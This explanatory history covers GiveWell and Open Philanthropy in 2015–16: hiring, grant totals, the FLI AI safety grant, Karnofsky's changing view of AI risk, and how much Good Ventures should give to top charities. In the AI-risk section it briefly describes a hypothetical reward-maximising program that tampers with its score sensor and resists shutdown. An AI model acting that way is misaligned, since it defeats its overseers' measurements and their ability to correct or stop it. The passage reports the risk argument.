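# GiveWell in 2015: Open Philanthropy's growth and how much Good Ventures should give to top charities

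## The organisations involved and how Open Philanthropy grew in 2015

GiveWell is a US nonprofit that studies charities and publishes a short list of those where it thinks a donation does the most good. In 2015 it also housed Open Philanthropy, a project that looked for large grants that Good Ventures, a wealthy foundation, could make. Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its staff that year and made its first large grant on risks from advanced artificial intelligence. GiveWell also had to advise Good Ventures on how much to give to GiveWell's recommended charities. Money given to those charities would not be available for grants that Open Philanthropy might find later.

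Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that serve the global poor through cheap, well-evidenced programmes. GiveWell calls the charities it recommends most strongly *top charities*. In 2015 there were four: the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets; GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people; and the Deworm the World Initiative and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treat parasitic worms. Because even an excellent charity may not be able to use much more money well, GiveWell also estimates each one's *room for more funding*, the additional money it could use well in a given period. At the end of 2014, for example, GiveWell rated deworming among the most promising programmes it knew, but the deworming charities it had found could absorb only limited extra money.

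Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Tuna joined GiveWell's board before the two organisations' joint project existed. In September 2011 GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any kind of giving opportunity in any sector, and Good Ventures became its funding partner. The partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project on August 20, 2014. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that they wanted a name that did not belong to one partner alone, and that the work had become "extremely different" from recommending evidence-backed charities. The new name was only a brand at that point, and everyone who worked under it was formally on the staff of GiveWell or Good Ventures.

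Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, chooses causes before grants. It compares causes on three criteria, defined in Coefficient Giving (2025). Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, which matters because a dollar usually goes further where few others give. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can contribute to further progress. In 2015 the staff often wrote "uncrowdedness" for neglectedness. According to Karnofsky (2015), in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, a cause had to stand out on one criterion and be reasonably strong on the other two; the staff did not average the three. Land use reform, such as looser zoning rules, made the list with only moderate importance because almost nobody was advocating for it in the public interest. Health care policy looked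 very important but very crowded, and the staff hoped to find less crowded areas within it.

### The goals of March 2015 and what became of them

Karnofsky had hoped to commit to a few causes by the end of 2014, each with a staff member for several years and $5–30 million a year available to spend. His team instead drew up a longer list of priorities and decided to act when they found an outstanding grant or job candidate in one of them. In March 2015 they gave themselves six months to reach the late stages of at least one "big bet" in each of two areas, US policy and global catastrophic risks (dangers that could massively disrupt civilisation). A big bet meant a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire. They rated their chances as "moderate" and planned to narrow the list if they failed.

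In US policy, Open Philanthropy's first choice was to hire someone to work on criminal justice reform, factory farming or macroeconomic policy. For catastrophic risks, it was to hire someone for biosecurity, which covers natural pandemics and accidental or deliberate releases of pathogens. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* on these risks gave as reasons that governments already spent heavily on biosecurity, that philanthropists spent little, and that the field involved so many kinds of institution that a generalist would struggle with it. The goal for scientific research was less specific, and was to have a clear set of priorities by the end of the year.

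By September the US policy team had made two hires, one more than its goal. Progress on catastrophic risks was mixed. Staff had put a lot of time into the AI grant, which came to about $1.2 million, well short of the $5 million mark, and the biosecurity post was still empty. In its September check-in, GiveWell called this progress "suboptimal in hindsight" because staff could have reached the same decision on the grant in less time and used the rest for the biosecurity search, which didn't end until spring 2016.

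By September, the team could no longer meet its science goal. Karnofsky had already described part of the problem in GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project* post on its plans for the year. The scientists he most wanted to consult were often reluctant to talk, or to be candid about what deserved money, whereas policy experts tend to see explaining things to outsiders as part of their job. The team also hadn't found a way to take a quick first look at a scientific field. It gave up on setting priorities in 2015 and worked on recruiting scientific advisers, starting by increasing the hours of one part-time adviser, Lily Kim, from about five a week to twenty.

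### Who did the work

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, published in April 2016, Karnofsky counted six people who were spending more than half their time on Open Philanthropy in January 2015. Alexander Berger led the work on US policy and Howie Lempel led the work on catastrophic risks. Both worked mainly on hiring and choosing causes, and recommended a few grants. David Roodman wrote long reviews of research literature, including one on the danger of geomagnetic storms to power grids. Nick Beckstead had just joined. Tuna and Karnofsky chose causes and oversaw the rest.

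Over the following fifteen months six more joined them:

- Chloe Cockburn, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, took charge of criminal justice reform at the end of August 2015.
- Lewis Bollard came from the Humane Society of the United States in the autumn to lead on farm animal welfare.
- Daniel Dewey took on risks from advanced AI, at first on trial.
- Luke Muehlhauser helped to select causes in the social sciences, as Beckstead did in the life sciences.
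- Helen Toner and Nicole Ross ran the process for recommending grants and writing them up for the public.

In mid-2016, Jaime Yassif started as biosecurity officer, and Chris Somerville, Heather Youngs and Daniel Martin-Alarcon started as full-time scientific advisers.

### Why hiring came before grants

Hiring Cockburn counted as equal to a $5 million grant because GiveWell expected her to recommend at least that much in grants every year. This made her appointment a larger decision than any grant the project had made.

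Karnofsky also thought some causes would be hard to fund well without a specialist. Criminal justice reform had many organisations to choose from, and policy could change at the local, state or federal level. Macroeconomic policy was complicated. Land use reform and international labour mobility had so few people and groups to support that a full-time officer would have run out of useful work, so Berger could follow those fields part-time and wait for a good grant to appear.

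The method relied heavily on one person's judgement. In GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer*, the staff wrote that their bet on Cockburn would be a major input into every later grant in her field, and that they would be "spot-checking reasoning" rather than verifying the whole case. This made Open Philanthropy less open, since a published write-up could no longer contain the full argument for a grant. Cockburn had sent in her résumé by email. The staff interviewed her at length, read her memos, spoke to eight references and paid her for ten hours of trial work, part of which she spent discussing a paper that argued for longer sentences for some crimes. They admitted that they still had little evidence about her political savvy and strategic judgement. The worry about Bollard was that he had only three years of experience. Karnofsky (2015), in *Incoming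 Program Officer*, called that hire "a risky proposition" and accepted the risk partly because farm animal welfare had relatively few organisations in it, so existing contacts mattered less.

By April 2016 Open Philanthropy was short of managers instead of staff. Many of the team were still new, and new programme officers had to work intensively with Karnofsky or Berger until they understood each other's thinking. Karnofsky expected this to take less time as the officers gained autonomy. Until then he planned to slow hiring and focus on grantmaking, which would also help the team learn what sort of people to hire next. He and Beckstead were about to spend significant time on AI too, leaving them even less time for other work.

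### How much money moved

Published totals for Open Philanthropy's grants in 2015 differ by a factor of up to three because they measure different things. In its metrics report, GiveWell counted 20 grants, worth $6.4 million, that Good Ventures made on Open Philanthropy's advice during GiveWell's "metrics year", February 2015 to January 2016. This total excludes Good Ventures' gifts to top charities. The largest grant was the AI grant, followed by $1 million for Fed Up, a campaign on US monetary policy. The smallest was a $2,000 prize for work on the history of philanthropy.

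The other figure, "under $20 million", comes from Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. He counted a grant once its investigator had recommended it and he and Tuna had approved it, even if the paperwork was unfinished and no money had gone out. The two figures are easy enough to reconcile, because GiveWell's report mentions about $10 million more in conditionally approved grants that Good Ventures had not yet made, which would bring the total to roughly $16 million.

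By Karnofsky's measure, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $100 million in grants in 2016, not counting a further $50 million for top charities. Its team barely grew that year. It had hoped to recommend at least $10 million in each of three fields, and reached about $21 million in biosecurity, $20 million in criminal justice reform and $15 million in farm animal welfare. All three fields had a new programme officer, so hiring first and making grants second produced the volume Karnofsky wanted, but he thought it was too early to see results from most of the grants.

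Good Ventures' grants through Open Philanthropy fell from $8.1 million in 2014 to $6.4 million in 2015, while GiveWell's total running costs rose from about $1.8 million to $3.4 million. About two-thirds of the 2015 costs went to Open Philanthropy, or more than a third of a dollar for each dollar granted. That ratio is much less alarming for a team that described its own growth as its main output than it would be for an established foundation.

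### GiveWell's charity work and the cap on Good Ventures' support

GiveWell's older work is recommending charities, and in 2015 it tracked a record $110.1 million in donations to them, up from about $28 million in 2014. Good Ventures gave $70.4 million of this, including the $44.4 million that GiveWell recommended in November.

The research behind it grew much less. GiveWell reviewed its charity work in spring 2016 and reported that it had met its main goals. It had updated its work on all four top charities and trained new managers, which cut the share of Hassenfeld's time spent on charity research and its management from 36% to 26%. But it had found no new top charity, and it had published only two new reports on types of programme, both based largely on work from 2014. The reviewers conceded that GiveWell could probably have moved most of the same money by only updating its existing list.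 They also thought they had spent too long training some people for research when those people would have suited other jobs.

Staff numbers grew from 11 at the end of 2013 to 32 at the end of 2015. To see where the added capacity went, GiveWell converted staff hours into "co-founder equivalents", a rough unit in which an entry-level recruit's hour counted as a tenth of a founder's. Charity research took 0.9 co-founder equivalents in both 2012 and 2015, while Open Philanthropy went from 0.7 to 4.1. One reader commented that the founders and senior researchers were "jumping ship" and that GiveWell's credibility would suffer. A staff member replied that both founders still stood behind the recommendations, and attributed the slow growth in output to the transfer of senior people and the time needed to train new ones. GiveWell's figures support the point about the transfer, but they also support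 much of the reader's complaint.

The shift changed who paid for GiveWell itself. Since October 2013 GiveWell had capped its requests to Good Ventures at 20% of its operating budget, leaving other donors to cover the rest. It set that cap when GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy, was a small part of the budget. By August 2015 the project accounted for about half of operating expenses, and GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) replaced the single cap with separate caps of 20% of the costs of top-charity work and 50% of the costs of Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures had given $240,000 towards operations in 2014, apart from office space and a research grant of about $650,000. For 2015 GiveWell planned to ask for about $1.2 million, according to its *Explanation of change in our request for funding from Good Ventures*, a paper for the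 June board meeting. The same paper limited any individual donor to 10% of total expenses.

### Separation and a new name

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had for some time expected to separate. People whom Open Philanthropy approached would look up GiveWell and misunderstand what the project funded. GiveWell had a reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work, which more debatable grants could damage. GiveWell's board approved the terms on April 25, 2017, with Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld excluded from the vote because they had interests on both sides. Karnofsky had hoped to finish the split by the end of 2016, but it took effect on June 1, 2017. GiveWell sold the project's assets for $2.65 million to a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC, and 15 employees moved there, including Karnofsky, who stepped down as GiveWell's co-executive director.

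The new body was a limited liability company, not a charity. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that this structure gave up a tax deduction on running costs in return for the freedom to recommend investments, and possibly political donations, as well as grants. The two organisations kept sharing an office at first. As of December 2025, Tuna, who chairs the former Open Philanthropy, still sat on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld sat on the former Open Philanthropy's board.

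Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. By then it was advising many donors besides Good Ventures, and had directed more than $100 million of their money in 2024. Tuna and Moskovitz remained by far its largest source of funds, having given over $4 billion since the partnership began.

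## How AI risk became a priority between early 2015 and spring 2016

Three years before Open Philanthropy made its first large grant on AI risk, Holden Karnofsky publicly argued against donating to the best-known charity working on the problem, the Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers feared that an AI much more intelligent than people would pursue goals that conflicted with human interests, and they wanted to work out in advance how to give such a system safe goals. Karnofsky had met some of the institute's supporters in 2007 and never thought the subject silly, though he didn't think the institute was a good place to donate. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

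### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows its results to a person, who decides what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look again, and the software has no goal it could advance by tricking the user. Karnofsky expected very advanced AI to work as a tool too, because almost all software did.

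Karnofsky thought agents were far more dangerous than tools. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked an agent's goals before anyone switched it on. He argued that a small mistake in the goals, or in the agent's model of the world, could be fatal, and that nobody could run experiments first. He therefore thought the institute was promoting the riskier design by planning for agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) by classing the tool as a kind of "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions, although Karnofsky had already denied that the two were the same.

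He also complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements, and this turned out to matter more than the argument about tools. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a 2016 Open Philanthropy retrospective, Karnofsky wrote that he had assumed more important topics were more likely to have a community of qualified experts. No such experts endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. The difference between tools and agents was his best guess at those counterarguments.

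### What the experts' silence meant

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's questions, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. He heard few concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

GiveWell's staff began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which GiveWell first published in August 2015, lists interviews from early 2014 with the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. By June the staff disagreed about what they had learned. In GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), Alexander Berger ranked AI third, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), and expected it to get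 less money than either. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment supporting their view, and he suggested funding one even if it proved them right. Karnofsky added a note that he found the cause considerably more promising. He guessed that researchers were inactive despite a reasonable chance that action would help, rather than out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

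That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to something far greater, with goals that did not match human interests. In one deliberately simple example, a factory's AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. The AI understands its instructions, and the danger is that it pursues a badly chosen goal too effectively.

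Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought it a clearer version of what MIRI had been arguing for years without much success. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it received a lot of favourable attention. Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field reported that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The critics he read did not persuade him, and none used his argument about tools. The debate over the book was an obvious time for experts to raise any strong counterargument they had.

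The staff then paused their investigation to wait for a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Howie Lempel attended for Open Philanthropy with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the project on AI. After the conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million for such research. The letter and the reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterarguments did not exist, though he didn't take the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. He now thought the silence was due to no academic field having the relevant expertise, because the risks mixed technical and social questions and had little to do with any near-term problem.

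Some of the reasoning about the letter was less convincing. In the cause report, the staff wrote that if the signatories did want research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If the signatories had not meant that, the staff argued, experts were failing to examine the issue, which was also a reason for concern. Because the staff drew the same conclusion from either interpretation, the letter did not add much support for it.

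Researchers were also getting impressive results from deep learning, in which large networks learn from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Karnofsky came to think that these methods might make agents easier to build than tools. The methods also produced systems that people could not easily inspect, whereas he had pictured a tool whose reasoning its users could read. Meanwhile, he was growing more confident in the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them had worried about AI for years, and he admitted that his growing confidence in them made him more willing to believe their arguments.

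### The ranking in March 2015

By March 2015 Karnofsky considered AI highly important, but biosecurity still came first. He rated biological threats as the most dangerous on his list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". AI was in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms.

Musk's gift equalled about five years of combined spending by MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced Musk had convinced other donors too, and that the cause had stopped being neglected just as he came to believe in it. He decided to follow FLI's grant competition closely and see which good proposals went unfunded.

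### The Future of Life Institute grant

FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for the competition, and nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million from Open Philanthropy.

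The staff settled on the exact sum at the review panel's meeting in late June. They focused on the proposals that would be funded only if there was extra money, and chose $1,186,000 because it would let FLI fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. FLI announced 37 winning projects, totaling about $7 million, in its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

Musk's conditions made Open Philanthropy's grant more useful than its size suggests. His contribution was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's $2 million, so every short project FLI accepted would leave some of the later money without a project to fund. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded many applicants with short projects to spread their work and budgets over a longer period.

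The winners included Russell and others who were studying how AI systems could learn what people value, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Other grants went to MIRI, to research on autonomous weapons, and to a policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The staff liked this variety because they thought it was too early to know which lines of research would matter. They also valued the competition as the first to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety work, and didn't want to discourage good applicants.

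Open Philanthropy's staff mainly worried that the research might contribute nothing useful. They also thought that some projects would have found money elsewhere, and that more attention to the field might lead to bad regulation, though on balance they expected the grant to reduce that risk. Working with FLI had been awkward at times, because FLI wanted both their honest advice on the proposals and their money. An early estimate from FLI had led them to expect significantly more very strong proposals than they found. FLI had also told finalists that requests for under $100,000 had a better chance, which pushed budgets down. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly for that reason. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented, although it was then the area of AI making the fastest progress.

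GiveWell disclosed many personal ties, which show how small a circle Open Philanthropy was working in. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Luke Muehlhauser of GiveWell had previously run MIRI, which submitted two proposals. MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell research analysts. Beckstead was a trustee of another applicant, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. FLI's review panel chose the winners, which limited the scope for favouritism, but Amodei sat on that panel.

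About eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole competition and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy's staff thought their own effect on those totals was probably small. They estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had needed the extra money, and that six of these had gone fairly well. They also credited Amodei's support with getting four funded proposals through the first round, possibly including some of those eight. One new worry was that some academics might describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant.

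Lempel thought the benefits were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time. He and Dewey supplied most of the judgements in this review, and both had helped with the competition, so the review was hardly independent. That makes their doubt about the time more persuasive. The doubt also fits GiveWell's admission in September 2015 that the investigation had slowed the search for a biosecurity officer.

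### From September 2015 to the May 2016 case

The competition showed that Musk's money was not enough to fund all the good proposals, which had still needed another funder. In September GiveWell put further work on AI at the top of its plans for catastrophic risks, alongside the biosecurity search. The staff had thought in March that the field was too small to occupy a specialist, but by September they saw the number of projects growing quickly and had engaged Dewey to survey the field.

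In April 2016 Karnofsky named AI a major priority for the year. He expected that the time he and Beckstead would spend on it would slow the search for new causes and efforts to compare the cost-effectiveness of different grants. The focus on AI was also one of his reasons for setting no target for scientific research that year.

Karnofsky published the argument in two posts in May 2016. One of them, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. For example, AI would meet this definition if it could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at a cost similar to that of human workers. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this estimate moderately robust, and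 was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

The second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied Open Philanthropy's usual three criteria. On importance, Karnofsky expected AI to be good for the world on balance but saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Someone might misuse a very powerful technology, or a system might cause an accident by pursuing the wrong goal. He illustrated the accident risk with a program that learns to maximise a reward, such as the score in a video game. With enough ability and access to the real world, the program could tamper with the sensor that reports the score and try to avoid being shut down. Developers might see nothing wrong in testing, because the program would have had no opportunity to do these things.

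Karnofsky considered the cause neglected because few of the many people working on AI studied its risks, and those who did had little contact with mainstream researchers. Musk was by then focusing on OpenAI, a new research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. If transformative AI was far away, it might use methods so different from those of 2016 that safety work done that early would be irrelevant. The 20-year estimate weakened this objection, and his advisers had shown him technical problems that people could start on at once. Even if that research led nowhere, funding it would increase the number of trained people thinking about the risks.

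### How well the evidence supported the decision

Karnofsky had good reason to abandon his old view of the experts, because it had led to a wrong prediction about how they would react to *Superintelligence*. But this only removed an objection to the cause. He needed other evidence that transformative AI might come soon and that grants could make it safer.

The published evidence for the 10% figure was thin. In the survey that Karnofsky thought most useful, leading AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. These results fitted his estimate, but he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He gave more weight to the views of Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three early-career researchers who were his friends. With three others, they made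 an unpublished list of the main abilities that AI still lacked and discussed how hard each would be to achieve. They found no item that clearly required decades of work, and their combined views suggested a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that he could not expect these conversations to convince readers, who had no way to check them.

He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists, and there is some evidence for this. Steinhardt had represented Open Philanthropy in Puerto Rico, and Amodei had reviewed the applications for the grant. Both had informed the cause report and then helped produce the forecast, so the apparently separate reasons for confidence came partly from the same few people.

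To test his views, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers to talk, trying especially to reach sceptics, and spoke to 25. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Fewer were strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected were very sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question. Karnofsky said the conversations had made him only slightly more positive, which seems about right.

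The argument about importance was also incomplete, because the 10% was only the chance that transformative AI would arrive, not the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but he gave no figure for its probability or for how much a grant might reduce the danger. He judged that the stakes were high enough to make up for these discounts. He may well have been right, but his published figures were not enough to show that a dollar spent on AI would do more good than one spent on biosecurity or on GiveWell's top charities.

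In 2016, though, he was mainly committing a year of senior staff time, with a review at the end and no target for grants. A rough but carefully considered estimate of a 10% chance of something on the scale of the industrial revolution was enough to justify that, but it was much weaker support for placing AI above every other cause.

### The AI programme since 2016

One of the first grants under the new priority went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records a $500,000 gift to MIRI in August 2016, which Open Philanthropy recommended despite "strong reservations" about its research.

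The programme has since grown much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 2025 figure is almost 300 times the FLI grant and about a third of Coefficient Giving's total for that year, just over $1 billion. For 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion to this AI work alone, including $352 million in August. Karnofsky had estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was reporting that many experts thought it might arrive within the next few years.

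## The November 2015 recommendation on how much Good Ventures should give

GiveWell recommended the same few charities to Good Ventures and to thousands of smaller donors, and each side's best decision depended on what the other did. In December 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* described the problem with two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob. Each wants to fill a charity's funding gap and can afford to fill all of it. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill the gap, she can spend her money elsewhere. Bob can reason the same way, so each gains by hiding their plans and waiting. GiveWell thought they should instead be honest with each other and each pay half.

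GiveWell had just dealt with a real case in which a donor who planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) wanted the charity to raise as much as $8.3 million, while GiveWell thought $6.3 million was enough. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, it would have sent SCI $1 million less from other people, so the gift would have added nothing to the total. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. Later that month, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* offered a similar compromise to any donor who disagreed with a target and wrote in to say so.

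Good Ventures posed the same problem on a larger scale, since in 2014 it planned to give slightly more than all the individual donors combined. If it had waited until January and topped up each charity to its target, other donors' choices among the top charities would have made no difference. GiveWell and Good Ventures agreed to announce the foundation's grants before December, when most individuals give. GiveWell still considered its forecast of individual giving when it set the amounts.

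### Why the question grew in 2015

At the end of 2014, GiveWell thought that GiveDirectly had room for about $40 million in additional funding and that the other three top charities had room for about $18 million between them. A year later its estimates were $98.2 million for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), $84.0 million for GiveDirectly, $26.3 million for SCI and $19.0 million for the Deworm the World Initiative. AMF was negotiating five bednet distributions worth $70.4 million and expected to have only $20.1 million available. Deworm the World now hoped to expand into countries such as Pakistan and Nepal.

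Good Ventures also wanted to give more, and in late 2014 it asked GiveWell whether larger grants could help the top charities grow as organisations. The main result was a separate $25 million grant to GiveDirectly, which Good Ventures awarded in June 2015 and announced in August. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures’ $25 million grant to GiveDirectly*, the charity would probably spend $6–9 million of it on a marketing team to find donors outside GiveWell's audience. The rest would go on cash transfers, some in joint projects with aid agencies and governments.

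GiveDirectly had submitted plans for grants ranging from $23.5 million to $89 million. GiveWell chose $25 million because that was enough to pursue both the marketing and the partnerships in full. GiveWell had told the charity to think in terms of about $20 million, and conceded that this had probably influenced the proposals. In earlier conversations, GiveDirectly had seen no promising way to use extra money to support its growth. GiveWell had the impression that Good Ventures' interest had prompted the charity to think harder about it. If so, a charity's room for more funding can depend partly on how much a donor seems ready to give.

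When it announced the grant, Good Ventures didn't expect to close the top charities' funding gaps in the foreseeable future. It wanted them to have many donors, which would make their finances more robust. But it had not decided how much to give at the end of the year. By November it could have given the top charities anywhere from nothing to more than $100 million, and it asked GiveWell to recommend an amount.

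### Ranking funding gaps instead of charities

GiveWell had previously treated each charity's room for more funding as a single figure. In *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), GiveWell divided it into separate funding gaps and ranked those, because a charity's first million dollars can do much more good than its twentieth.

GiveWell considered a funding gap "capacity-relevant" if filling it would help the charity develop as an organisation. AMF had worked in only two countries and already had the money to enter two more. Another $6.5 million would let it enter a fifth, where it could learn whether its methods still worked. SCI had no capacity-relevant gap, because GiveWell could not tell how SCI would spend the money or check afterwards how it had been spent. GiveWell also included an "incentive" gap to ensure that each top charity got at least $1 million, so that other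 organisations would have a reason to seek its recommendation even if they were unlikely to rank first.

All other money was for "execution", meaning more of the charity's existing programme. GiveWell split it into three levels according to how likely the charity was to need it:

- Without all of its level 1 funding, a charity would more likely than not have to hold back work for lack of money.
- With level 2 filled as well, there was about an 80% chance that money would not hold it back.
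- With level 3 filled too, the chance rose to about 95%.

The ranking also depended on how much good each programme did per dollar. GiveWell estimated that AMF and Deworm the World were about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and SCI about five times. The deworming estimates relied on a small chance of a very large benefit. Most staff thought deworming probably had little or no effect.

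### The 5% budget and the cash benchmark

The ranking left open how far down the list of gaps Good Ventures should fund. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Karnofsky proposed two rules for all of the foundation's grants, including those from Open Philanthropy.

The first was a budget of 5% of the available capital each year. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes, so the percentage would have to rise, but Open Philanthropy did not yet have the staff to find enough good grants. Karnofsky chose 5% because US law requires private foundations to pay out at least that much, which makes it a low rate for a large foundation. It was also roughly the return, after inflation, the couple could expect on their investments, so they could give 5% a year and still have about as much left for later.

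The second rule was that a grant should look significantly better than giving the same money directly to extremely poor people. Karnofsky chose this benchmark because he expected that donors could give away very large sums this way at any time in the next couple of decades. He admitted that the standard might be too low if Open Philanthropy later found many better opportunities, but he could not yet see where it would find several billion dollars' worth.

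Because the benchmark was based on cash transfers alone, a gift to GiveDirectly could beat it if the money also helped the charity grow or paid for useful experiments. GiveDirectly could therefore receive a grant even though the rule was based on its own programme.

For grants that mainly benefited Americans, the cash benchmark became a "100x" standard. It assumes that a person's wellbeing *U* rises with the logarithm of their income *c*:

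*U* = *k* ln *c*

Here *k* is a constant that is the same for everyone. A small increase in income adds *k*/*c* to wellbeing per dollar, so an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. Doubling a person's income adds *k* ln 2 to their wellbeing, however rich or poor they were to begin with.

Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019) gives the incomes for this calculation, which were a little over $34,000 a year for the average American and about $290 for the average GiveDirectly recipient. A donor could use $34,000 to double one American's income for a year or, after overheads of about 10%, the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients, which Open Philanthropy rounded to 100. A $1 million grant for US policy therefore had to raise average Americans' incomes by a total of more than $100 million to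 beat cash transfers.

The logarithmic assumption is common and has some support from surveys of life satisfaction, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged credible arguments that it gives too much or too little weight to high incomes. GiveWell has also revised its view of cash transfers, estimating in October 2024 that GiveDirectly's programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously thought (GiveWell, *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program*, 2024).

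Karnofsky exempted grants from the benchmark if they were in causes that Open Philanthropy was only beginning to explore and their main purpose was learning. When a reader asked how to compare cash with reducing global catastrophic risks, he replied that the staff would use "gut judgments" if necessary. The benchmark was therefore much more useful for decisions about bednets than for decisions about AI.

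### Funging, matching and splitting

The best funding gaps at the top charities were all better uses of money than cash transfers, and Good Ventures could afford to fill them. Karnofsky held back from recommending that it fill every gap because GiveWell would then have to stop recommending those charities to individuals, who were likely to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and perhaps much more in future. He considered three ways for the foundation to share the cost with these donors.

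Suppose a charity has a funding gap of $100,000 and individuals will give it $30,000. The table shows what a foundation would do under each approach, and what would happen if one more individual gave $10,000.

| Approach | Foundation gives | Charity receives in total | Effect of another $10,000 from an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $70,000 | $100,000 | The charity gains nothing and the foundation saves $10,000 |
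| Matching | $30,000 | $60,000 | The charity gains $20,000 |
| Splitting, with a half share | $50,000 | $80,000 | The charity gains $10,000 |

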